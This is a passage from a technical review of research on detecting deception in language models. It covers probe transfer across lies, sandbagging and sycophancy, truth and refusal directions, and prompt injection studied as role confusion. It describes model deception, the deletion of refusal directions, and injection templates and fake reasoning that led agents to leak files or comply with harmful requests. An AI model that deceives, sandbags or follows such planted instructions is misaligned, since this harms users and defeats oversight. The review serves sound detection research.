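Many of the 16 probes also score responses similarly. When the researchers correlated the probes' scores over all the test responses, the probes fell into three clusters plus one outlier, the probe for inventing fake sources. Scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were especially similar, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. For linear probes, this correlation equals the covariance-adjusted cosine that Ying and colleagues used to predict transfer, so a few targeted probes might be able to replace all 16. But the researchers pooled all ten datasets for this analysis, so two probes could also correlate because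 both give higher scores to role-play than to multiple-choice answers, whether or not anyone is lying.

Probes trained on each dataset's own responses separate the deceptive ones from the honest ones almost perfectly, so a lack of any difference in the activations can't explain the poor transfer. But the probes may be detecting something other than deception. In the instructed-deception dataset, for example, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction to lie. The smallest dataset also has only 54 responses, which leaves about 11 for testing.

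Natarajan and colleagues didn't train a probe on all ten datasets together, which is the biggest gap in the argument against a universal probe. Their best single probe is the best of a set that were each trained on one pair of instructions. As the geometry showed, a probe trained on one subtype can fail on another even when a different linear probe detects both.

They also infer from a separate experiment that their probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of factual statements for only 2.5%. The design almost guarantees this result. The two classes contain the same statements and differ only in their instructions, so changing the statements changes both classes alike. The experiment shows that the instructions determine what the probe learns,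 but the model could be representing them as an intention, a role to play, or just recent words in its context.

### More flexible detectors have the same trouble

A detector that can combine directions in more complicated ways should transfer better than a linear probe if the probe's only problem is that it has to add them together. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a transcript ending with a question such as "Did you lie?" and answer yes or no. They used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, so fine-tuning could change the computation inside the model's layers as well as how the model reads out the result.

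The lies came from 12 settings. Models contradicted facts they had stated when asked neutrally, denied abilities they had, agreed with users' mistaken opinions, and gave false accounts of their own reasoning. The researchers trained each detector on about 5,000 examples from half of the lie types, then tested it on both halves. On the types it had trained on, its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it stayed at 0.70–0.75, barely better than the same model when prompted without training. Training on more types didn't help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

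Detectors transferred best between similar kinds of lies. One trained on false claims of inability at an ASCII task did well on chess games in which the model played badly on purpose and also claimed inability. Training on factual lies didn't help detect deception in role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of deception could hardly detect sandbagging.

So linearity isn't the only obstacle, since a detector that can compute far more than a weighted sum still learned something specific to its training data. Hopkins and colleagues trained no linear probes on these lies, so their result doesn't show that probes would have done just as well. A flexible detector can also fit a wider range of superficial patterns.

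The lies do have something in common. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when the researchers asked it to, without training on any type of lie. Some cases were easy because the system prompt ordered the lie, but a model that does this well must be using criteria that apply across many types.

### Is "deception" one thing to detect?

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure, and none of them has anything to do with the shape of the detector.

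1. *The model may not know why it answered as it did.* In one setting, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. It then picks a wrong answer with a star and justifies it without mentioning the star. If the computation that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, the model isn't hiding anything, and a detector built from the same model can't learn to report it.
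2. *Some labeled lies may be reflexes.* A model with little confidence in its answer may change it because of how the user phrased the question, with no aim of misleading anyone. A detector trained on such cases would learn to recognize agreement.
3. *The context may change what the model believes.* A model playing a company spokesperson may, while it plays the part, represent the company's story as true. A detector trained on these cases would learn to recognize a change of context.

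The second and third come from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. They compare it with simpler kinds in animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what the opponent believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is more like the opossum than the poker player. The same is probably true of the Liars' Bench models that answer wrongly after a formal greeting.

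Role-play makes labeling even harder. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks whether a facility's documents are secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely replied that they were, but it wrote the reply as a scene from a story that described its own posture. This would count as dishonest under MASK. After such prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it describe itself as Gemini again. But when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief, in which case "I am Qwen" wasn't a lie and a good detector should not flag it.

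They make a similar complaint about insider trading, one of the tests that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe passed. The scenario gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot called Alpha. The probe was trained on a model pretending to be a deceptive person, so it may have transferred because the model was again playing a deceptive character.

We can work out how much damage bad labels could do. Suppose a detector is perfect, every honest label is right, and a share q of the responses labeled deceptive are really honest. The detector ranks the real lies above all honest responses and the mislabeled ones no better than chance, so its AUROC is

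(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 = 1 − q/2

A perfect detector would score only 0.70–0.75 if 50% to 60% of the supposed lies were honest. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their original labels, about 25% changed, including 46% for one variety of sycophancy, and they used the revised labels in their main experiments. Random errors on that scale probably can't explain the whole failure, especially since the detectors reached 0.95 on the types of deception they were trained on. Systematic errors could explain more of it. If nearly all the role-play "lies" were sincere statements within a role, a detector could learn to recognize them in training, but a detector of real lies would correctly ignore them.

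Even if every label were correct, different kinds of deception might not share a mechanism. Smith and colleagues see no obvious reason why reflexive and strategic deception should have much in common inside a model, and by default they expect simpler kinds to have their own mechanisms. They compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may find each one by searching through moves, without any internal representation of "discovered attack".

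One reply is that a monitor may not need to detect whether a falsehood is strategic. In one role-play case that Hopkins and colleagues include, a drug company recalls a painkiller because of possible contamination, and its AI spokesperson tells a customer that the packaging was defective. The customer gets false information about a medicine whether the model was scheming, acting or following orders, and a company could reasonably want an alert in all three cases. But that category is defined by its effect on the customer, which gives us no reason to expect the model to have a single representation of it.

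### Deception that nobody asked for

Most training data for deception probes come from models instructed to deceive, while a deployed model would usually deceive without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt contained a scenario, a fact and a question about that fact. Prompts in the instructed set also included an instruction to be honest, omit the truth or fabricate something. Those in the spontaneous set included only an incentive to deceive, and a second language model judged which replies were deceptive.

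A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The 0.918 was the highest score among the combinations of training and test tokens tried.

Luikham suggests that a probe trained on spontaneous deception generalizes better either because the traces it learns are subtler or because noisier labels discourage it from relying on features of one setting. A simpler explanation is that instructed deception may just be easier to detect. If noise is equal in every direction, a difference-of-means probe's gap between honest and deceptive scores on a new kind of deception equals that kind's own gap times the cosine between the two shifts in mean activation. Luikham measured cosines of 0.52 for fabrication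 and 0.44 for omission, where random directions would give about 0.01, so a probe loses roughly half of the gap whichever way it transfers. Halving the gap lowers AUROC less when the gap is large. For spontaneous deception, an AUROC of 0.981 corresponds to a gap of 2.9 noise units, and half of that would give 0.85, somewhat worse than the actual 0.918. If instructed deception had a gap of 9, half of it would still give 0.999.

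Probes that also distinguished fabrications from omissions transferred much worse. One trained on instructed responses correctly classified 99.5% of honest spontaneous responses, but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. Random guessing among the three classes would get 33%. In the other direction, a probe trained on spontaneous responses correctly classified at least 92% of each class of instructed responses.

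In steering tests on prompts that only offered an incentive, adding the direction from instructed fabrication raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the direction from spontaneous fabrication raised it to 46. For omission, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect. The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, even though a probe trained on spontaneous deception barely detected it there (AUROC 0.604).

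Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, got much worse results on spontaneous deception. They trained linear probes on DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and deceptive answers about facts in a system prompt, and checked how often the deceptive answer to a prompt outscored the truthful one. The deceptive answer nearly always scored higher when the model was instructed to lie, but for spontaneous lies the result was at or near chance in both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

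Comparing answers to the same prompt is a harder test, which may explain part of the difference. When honest and deceptive responses come from different scenarios, a probe can do well by recognizing scenarios that tempt the model to deceive. But the sample of spontaneous lies was small, and some labels look doubtful. In one example, a religious leader asks a logistics AI about the safety of donation shipments, after an audit found that hidden explosives had passed through its checks. The answers labeled deceptive and truthful both reveal the explosives. The probe gave each a 9% probability of being a lie, which seems reasonable.

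### What failed transfer can and cannot show

A failed transfer test can help someone choose a detector even if the cause of the failure is unknown. It shows that a particular probe won't catch a particular kind of deception, or will catch it only with too many false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues took a detector trained on MASK and set its threshold to catch 99% of the lies in DolusChat. In Llama-3.1-8B, the detector also flagged roughly half of the truthful answers.

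The model may still have a direction common to both kinds. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on deceptive role-play in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then described each activation by its position along 100 principal components, the directions in which the role-play activations varied most, and searched for a small subset of these that would transfer better. They still trained the probe's weights on role-play alone, but they used labeled examples of the new kind of deception to choose the components.

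The AUROC on held-out examples rose to about 0.93 for the insider-trading reports, with an average of 15 components, and to about 0.83 for sandbagging, with an average of 14. Probes trained directly on these kinds of deception reached 0.94 and 0.87. Ordinary training on role-play had missed directions that worked well on them.

The search's result may be partly due to chance. A component unrelated to deception in role-play still gets a small weight, which has the right sign for sandbagging about half the time, and the search keeps any component that helps. Yoo and Skapars treat the result as an upper bound. When a language model instead chose the components by judging which ones described a general contrast, without any examples of the new kinds of deception, the AUROC rose to 0.881 on insider trading but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. The evidence that role-play shares a direction with sandbagging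 is therefore weaker than the evidence that it shares one with insider trading.

Failed transfer also can't show that the kind of deception caused the failure, because different kinds usually come from different datasets. Many of the sandbagging examples that Hopkins and colleagues used are choices between chess moves or multiple-choice answers, while the role-play examples have long prompts about a character and answers in full sentences. A detector may fail to transfer between them because of the format. Format may also explain why the factual probes of Ying and colleagues did poorly on sycophantic lies, which differ from factual statements in format as well as in motive.

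Successful transfer can also result from a shared format. *Rift* (2026) reports probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B that transferred between lies about different subjects, such as geography and science, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six tests. But every lie used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template's surface structure. To separate the effect of the format from that of the kind of deception, researchers would have to vary each while keeping the other fixed.

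## Studies that compare and remove directions: truth and refusal

A failed transfer test can't show whether two kinds of behavior share a direction, so researchers have also compared the directions themselves, and removed directions from the activations to see what a new probe can still find. Most of this work concerns truth (whether a statement is true or false) and refusal (when a model declines a request).

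### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues, whose study appeared in February 2026, propose that truth directions lie on a spectrum. Some work for every kind of truth, some for only one, and many fall in between. They tested this mainly in Llama-3.3-70B, with true and false statements of five types:

- *Definitional:* a triangle has three sides.
- *Empirical:* water boils at 100°C at sea level.
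- *Logical:* if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- *Fictional:* Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- *Ethical:* a short description of an action, which the reply calls wrong or not wrong.

Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on two datasets of lies.

The first contains sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again after a made-up expert endorsed a different answer. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the honest version, the same expert endorsed the model's original answer and the model kept it.

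The model therefore agrees with the expert in both versions, and a probe could get a perfect score by detecting that the expert is wrong. To test whether the probe detects the model giving in, we would also need cases in which the expert is wrong and the model does not give in. The same problem arises when a probe is meant to detect whether a model follows an injection, not just whether an injection is present.

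In the second dataset, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The dataset labels true statements as lies because the user expects false ones, though it's debatable whether "Paris is in France" is a lie in that situation. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it mostly ranked them backwards. You would expect this if the probe had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

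The probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. It can't have relied on literal truth alone, because the labels for literal truth are reversed in one dataset. The model may represent whether a statement meets the user's expectations, or the probe may combine directions that each work for a few datasets.

### Comparing directions by the scores they produce

To explain the pattern of transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' weights using the covariance-adjusted cosine introduced earlier, called the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. Unlike the ordinary cosine, it discounts directions along which activations hardly vary, since these hardly affect the probes' scores. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the first activation has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.01. The probes rank examples almost identically, and their Mahalanobis cosine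 is 0.98, but their ordinary cosine is −0.98.

Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, even for definitional and empirical truth, where the transfer AUROC was 0.99.

Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this relationship to future work, but a simple case explains much of it. Suppose the two classes in domain B are equally large and have bell-curve noise of the same shape. The best linear probe for B has a gap of D noise units, and the probe from A has a gap of d. The Mahalanobis cosine is then

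[d/√(1 + d²/4)] / [D/√(1 + D²/4)]

As d grows, this levels off at about the same rate as the AUROC. With D = 4:

| Gap of the probe from A | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.998 |

So the close fit largely follows from the mathematics. The measure also can't predict how a probe will do on a new kind of lie, because computing it requires a second probe trained on labeled examples of that kind, and anyone who has those examples can test the first probe on them directly.

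### Deleting directions in two stages

Concept erasure gives more direct evidence about what the domains share. Ying and colleagues adapted a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, deletes its direction from the activations and repeats. If v is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the deletion replaces each activation h with h − (h·v)v, which has no component along v. They did this in two stages:

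1. Train a probe on all domains together, delete its direction, and repeat. This yields a series of perpendicular directions that work across domains.
2. With those directions gone, run the same procedure separately on each domain.

The first general direction had a classification accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and up to 1.00 on reports about insider trading, and later general directions also did well across domains. Before the second stage, the researchers also deleted directions shared by only some of the domains. Probes could still classify each domain's own examples accurately, but the directions they found mostly did no better than chance on the other domains.

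This is good evidence that the domains differ. If every kind of truth moved activations along the same line, any remnant of that line would still work across domains.

The evidence for a general direction is weaker, since each one found in the first stage could be a sum of specific directions. The number of directions also doesn't show how many ways the model represents truth. Suppose false statements differ from true ones by (1, 1) on average, and the first probe uses only the first number. Deleting that number leaves the second, which still separates the classes, so INLP finds two directions even though the average difference lies along only one. In the paper, the number of shared directions deleted before the second stage ranges from 14 to 22.

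LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids this problem. It makes the average activations of true and false statements equal while changing the activations as little as possible. After that, no linear probe can predict the labels of that data with a lower logistic regression loss than a constant guess.

Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time, then trained new probes. Probes for the erased type performed at chance, while the others still classified their own type almost perfectly. But some of these other probes no longer transferred to each other's types. Their earlier transfer must have depended on directions shared with the erased type.

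This is the best evidence in the study for directions of intermediate generality, because separate perpendicular directions would have produced no transfer to begin with. The researchers also fitted a model of shared subspaces to all the results, and the subspaces shared by three to six domains had the most weight. The fit is only a rough guide because it assumes that AUROC above chance adds up across subspaces.

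### Steering and the effect of post-training

To check whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

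The specific directions slightly raised the odds of the correct answer, to about 1.05 times their original value, and the general direction slightly lowered them, to about 0.93 times. Both effects were largest where the model already strongly favored the correct answer, so the intervention mostly adjusted its confidence.

The general direction may have failed because it is only a sum of specific ones, as mentioned earlier, but the choice of questions could also explain the failure. The test contained only factual questions, while the direction came from training data that included sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction did even worse on these questions, so mixing some of it into the general direction could account for the harm. A fairer test would also measure whether the general direction reduces sycophantic lies.

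Ying and colleagues then compared chat models with their base models, which are text predictors that haven't yet been post-trained to act as assistants. Probes trained on all the truth types except ethical truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter base models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. The researchers conclude that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The experiment doesn't test that explanation. In Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only when they penalized large weights more heavily.

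Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophancy and lying have more in common than this suggests. Pandey studied attention heads, which carry information between tokens. In twelve models, 40–87% of the heads that responded most to a user's wrong answer were also among those that responded most to false statements. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% and left accuracy on factual statements about the same.

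Probes trained on sycophancy detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83–0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey also trained two models to be less sycophantic, which changed this transfer by less than 0.026.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Pandey read activations at the end of the prompt, before any reply, and compared users who were wrong with users who were right. Those probes detect an error in the user's claim, so it makes sense that they resemble probes for false statements. Ying and colleagues averaged activations over the model's reply to a multiple-choice question, which adds differences in format and timing.

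Pandey's results for opinions also show that the same heads can write along different directions. When models agreed with users on contested questions, many of the heads involved were the same as for factual errors, but the direction was nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.14. Whether factual and opinion sycophancy share a representation may depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a more unified representation of the two in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B.

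### Evidence for several separate truths

Orgad, Toker and colleagues had already argued in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that models have no universal representation of truth. They trained probes on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews, to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Most probes did better than chance on other datasets, but rarely better than a simple score based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. The probes transferred better between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts, so the researchers called the representation "skill-specific".

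This comparison matters because a probe might transfer by detecting low confidence, which the output probabilities already reveal. The scoring also made transfer easier to find, since it counted a perfectly reversed ranking as a success.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a stronger conclusion from seven question-answering datasets. Most of their probes on Qwen2.5-7B had cosines below 0.5 with one another, which they call near-orthogonal. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The probes for two trivia datasets had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. Overall, the cosine accounted for only 35% of the variation in how much performance probes lost when transferred, so low cosines are weak evidence that the probes share nothing.

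In their other experiments, which are harder to dismiss, a probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than one trained on that task. No weighted sum of the six separate probes did as well either, and more flexible probes didn't help. If one direction predicted correct answers well on every task, training on six tasks should have come closer to finding it. But a probe trained on all seven did nearly as well as the task-specific probes, so one linear probe could work on many tasks once it had examples of each.

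Poor transfer also makes thresholds unreliable. Azizian and colleagues aimed to label at most 30% of the wrong answers on an unfamiliar task as correct. Ordinary probes mislabeled 34% of them on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more conservative way of setting the threshold cut the average to 9%, but the probes then labeled only 24% of the correct answers as correct.

In April 2026, Poulis and colleagues found further limits when they made statements harder to check. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for simple facts transferred to statements joining two facts, but not to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany," followed by five cities. A probe trained on counting over two cities, which only requires comparing two facts, had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the model's activations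 did contain the information, but along a direction the first probe had not learned.

The failure on harder arithmetic was different, because even a probe trained on equations with three operations reached only 0.59 on them under one prompt. If the model hasn't worked out whether an equation is correct, no choice of training data will let a probe detect it. The harder statements were also longer, so length may have contributed to the failures.

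Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the direction for the statement alone. But the question also helped probes trained on two-operation arithmetic, which then detected simple false statements with an AUROC of 0.96.

The spectrum account resolves two of the disagreements. Probes can transfer between some kinds of truth but not others because different kinds share only some directions. Probes with a low ordinary cosine similarity can still transfer well because that measure counts directions that barely affect the scores.

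It doesn't explain why directions change with the layer, the prompt or the difficulty of the statement. It also doesn't account for the failures on left-out tasks in Azizian and colleagues' study, but that study asked whether a model's own answer is correct, which depends partly on what the model knows. Ying and colleagues mostly asked whether a given statement is true. A model could represent the truth of statements in a fairly general way and the correctness of its own answers differently for each task.

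The account is also hard to refute, because a spectrum from fully general to fully specific can fit almost any pattern of transfer. It would be more convincing if it predicted which new kinds of falsehood a probe would miss.

### From one refusal direction to many

Refusal once seemed the clearest case of a behavior with one direction. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that deleting a single direction made chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the deletion in another experiment, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%.

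Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that this direction is not unique. They searched for directions that increase refusal when added and reduce it when deleted, with little effect on harmless requests. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that still controlled refusal when mixed in any positive proportions. They call such a set a concept cone.

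The results for adding directions are less surprising than those for deleting them. If refusal depended on a single direction, adding any vector from a whole cone around it would increase refusal, because each would point partly along it. But five perpendicular vectors could each account for at most a fifth of that direction's squared length on average, so deleting one should remove only about a fifth of the signal.

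Perpendicular directions can affect each other. The researchers found that deleting one changed how strongly another appeared in later layers, because the layers in between combine them. So they looked for directions that deleting the others didn't affect at any layer, and found several that controlled refusal. This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than a cosine similarity of zero. However, the search used the same target responses for every direction and selected directions for their effects, so it doesn't show how much each one varies across ordinary requests.

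In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used 11 sets of prompts that covered different reasons for refusing. Some requests were harmful, while others lacked necessary information, asked for something the model can't do, or treated the model as human. For each set, they subtracted the mean activation of harmless prompts from the mean activation of prompts that called for a refusal. Most of the resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

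Directions with these cosines can still share a large component. In the model with shared and private shifts, if two shifts of equal length have a cosine of 0.5, their shared part is 71% as long as each shift. Similarly, when Joad and colleagues broke activations into thousands of features, they found a small core of features that was active across the different kinds of refusal, and others that were specific to one kind, such as legal disclaimers.

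Adding almost any of the 11 directions had the same effect on refusal rates. The researchers tested them on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, every direction raised both rates to at least 92%. The wording of the refusals differed, however. The direction from requests that treated the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

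In Qwen-7B, however, the direction for incomplete requests left both rates at about 50%. And when an intervention makes a model refuse nearly everything, the rates can't show much difference between directions. But Joad and colleagues reported a similar tradeoff at lower strengths, although the directions for requests that weren't about safety took effect somewhat more gradually.

Deleting directions revealed larger differences. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the direction for any single set reversed at most 14% of refusals on a pool drawn from all the sets, while deleting one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 81%. This mixed direction strongly affected behavior, unlike the general truth direction of Ying and colleagues.

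### A common effect without a common readable direction

Steering depends on what later layers do with a direction, while a probe depends on how activations along that direction vary between examples. A toy model shows how much the two can differ. Suppose one number in the activation represents whether a request is harmful, another represents whether it lacks necessary information, and the model refuses if either exceeds 1. Harmful requests have the values (2, 0), incomplete ones (0, 2) and ordinary ones (0, 0).

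Adding 3 to either number makes the model refuse everything, so the two directions have the same effect. But a probe on the first number gives incomplete requests the same score as ordinary ones, so its AUROC for separating them is 0.5. Deleting the first number stops the model from refusing harmful requests, but it still refuses incomplete ones. Joad and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Nearly any direction could cause refusal, but deleting just one usually left most refusals in place.

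Conversely, a probe can read a direction that later layers don't use, as in the earlier example with payments and files. Steering along that direction then doesn't change the model's output.

In general, for a small push of size α along a direction v, the change in the model's tendency to refuse is about

α(g·v)

where g measures how sensitive that tendency is to each entry of the activation. Any direction with a positive g·v will increase refusal. A probe's gap depends instead on the shift δ between the two classes of examples and on the noise. Nothing in the mathematics requires δ and g to point the same way.

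Experiments on other behaviors show the same separation. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model's activations distinguished agreeing with a correct claim from merely complying with the user, but adding a direction computed from both affected both behaviors alike. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering Gemma-3 along a truth direction made its answers more accurate but did not make it less likely to give in to users. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a continuous range of directions for each concept and found that the best direction for probing was not the best for steering.

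Researchers can sometimes find a direction that works reasonably well for both detection and steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. These probes steered much better than ordinary ones, and their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Better steering doesn't help an alarm that never modifies the model, so even that small loss of accuracy isn't worthwhile there. The general truth direction could therefore still be a useful detector even though it fails to steer. Similarly, the common effect of the refusal directions doesn't imply that any one of them detects every kind of refusal.

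## Is following an injected instruction one thing inside the model?

Refusals look much the same whatever prompted them, but a model that follows an injected instruction might send money, leak a file or just write its summary as a poem. If the model represents what these actions have in common, a probe trained on some of them should detect the others. We start with evidence from ordinary instructions, which researchers can vary freely, often using a simple program to check whether the model followed them.

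### Ordinary instructions

*Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2025) tested four chat models with up to 13 billion parameters on 100 writing tasks, such as drafting a résumé. It combined each task with five types of instruction: include certain keywords, avoid them, use them a set number of times, leave placeholders, or end with a given sentence. A program labeled each response by checking whether the model had complied.

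The probes read the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They predicted compliance with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on held-out tasks, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on a held-out type of instruction. In case four training types were too few, the researchers repeated the test on a dataset with 25 types, but the probes still failed on new ones.

Even the success on new tasks may come partly from differences between the types of instruction. Suppose a model follows one type 90% of the time and another 30% of the time. A probe that detects only the type would then have an AUROC of 0.81 on equal numbers of both. It would work just as well on new tasks but be useless on a new type. Phi-3, which scored best on new tasks, followed one of the five types every time, so detecting the type could explain part of its score if the AUROC was calculated over all the types together.

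The direction had a small effect on behavior. Adding it to the activations raised the models' success rates by 2 to 6 percentage points, while adding random directions lowered them by 2 to 8. Heo and colleagues also found that the direction was more closely related to the phrasing of a prompt than to the difficulty of the task or instruction.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) go further in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, concluding that models have no universal mechanism for following instructions. They studied nine tasks in three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included writing a set number of words, producing valid JSON (a data format), avoiding a word, and writing a positive or negative review. They trained specialist probes for each task, and general probes on all nine together.

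The general probes had an average accuracy of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the model, and the specialists averaged 0.71 to 0.76. The gaps between the two, 0.04 to 0.08, are small compared with the standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.24. The standard deviations partly reflect differences between layers and text positions, including useless ones, so they aren't margins of error, and the averages are a poor guide to how accurate a well-placed probe could be. In all three models, the general probes beat the specialists on one task, writing about a given topic.

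The general probes also did worse than the specialists at their best layers, which is a fairer comparison. But a specialist should do better even if all nine tasks share a direction, because it can combine that direction with features specific to its task.

Transfer between tasks was mostly weak, with exceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the topic probe had an accuracy of 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and on avoiding a word. When Rocchetti and Ferrara deleted the directions that the general probe used, most specialist probes lost little accuracy, which suggests that they relied on other directions. However, the best probes for different tasks can come from different layers, and Rocchetti and Ferrara acknowledge that directions from one layer may not line up with activations from another, so some deletions may not have removed the information that the general probe used.

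The labels are a bigger problem, because the models in this study only read fixed responses and never followed or disobeyed an instruction themselves. Language models had written many of the responses in advance, and the rest came from collections such as film reviews. The researchers usually created a failure by pairing a prompt with a good response to a different request, such as a 20-word sentence for a prompt that asked for five words. A probe trained on these labels learns to detect whether a text fits a request.

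For some tasks, a probe may not even need the request, because JSON is valid or invalid regardless of the prompt. Probes for character counts passed 0.9 accuracy within the first few layers. A model is unlikely to have counted the characters and compared the total with the number requested by that point, so the probes may have found some other difference between the two sets of texts.

The fixed responses also explain why Rocchetti and Ferrara's results seem to conflict with those of Heo and colleagues. Heo and colleagues labeled the models' own behavior, and their probes predicted it before the first word of the response. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that probes were at chance until the response began, and concluded that models monitor their compliance as they write but don't plan it. But they paired the same prompts with both good and bad responses. A model's activations at one token can't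 depend on later tokens, so no probe could have beaten chance before the response began.

Their failed transfer is therefore the better evidence that models have no single direction for obeying instructions, although it comes from older models and simple rules about wording. Injections might still be more uniform, because every planted task conflicts with the user's request and comes from text that should have no authority.

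### Planted text that sounds like the user

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that injections succeed when the model represents planted text as coming from someone it should obey. Chat software marks each stretch of text with its role: system prompt, user, tool result, the model's private reasoning, or its reply. A model should treat a web page inside tool markers as information, never as a command.

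The researchers measured which role the model assigns to a text by training a linear probe to identify the role from the activation at each token. They trained it on passages from ordinary web pages, placing each one inside the markers for each of the five roles in turn. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only what the markers changed. A token's "Userness" is the probability the probe gives to the user role.

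Real users' messages kept a Userness of 76–88% in four models even when the researchers put the messages inside tool markers. The models seem to classify the speaker largely by style.

Ye and colleagues then gave an agent web pages to summarize and planted in them a command to upload a file of secrets. They wrapped the same command in 212 templates. Some templates labeled the text as coming from the user, and others imitated the chat markers of other models. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest band of Userness and 70% in the highest. They measured Userness only on the words of the command, so differences in Userness came from the surrounding text. Userness also predicted success among the templates that labeled the text as coming from the user.

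A related attack supports a causal link. The researchers added fake reasoning to harmful requests. This reasoning imitated the style of the model's own and argued that the model should comply. When they rephrased it to remove that style but keep the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments, such as one based on the color of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones.

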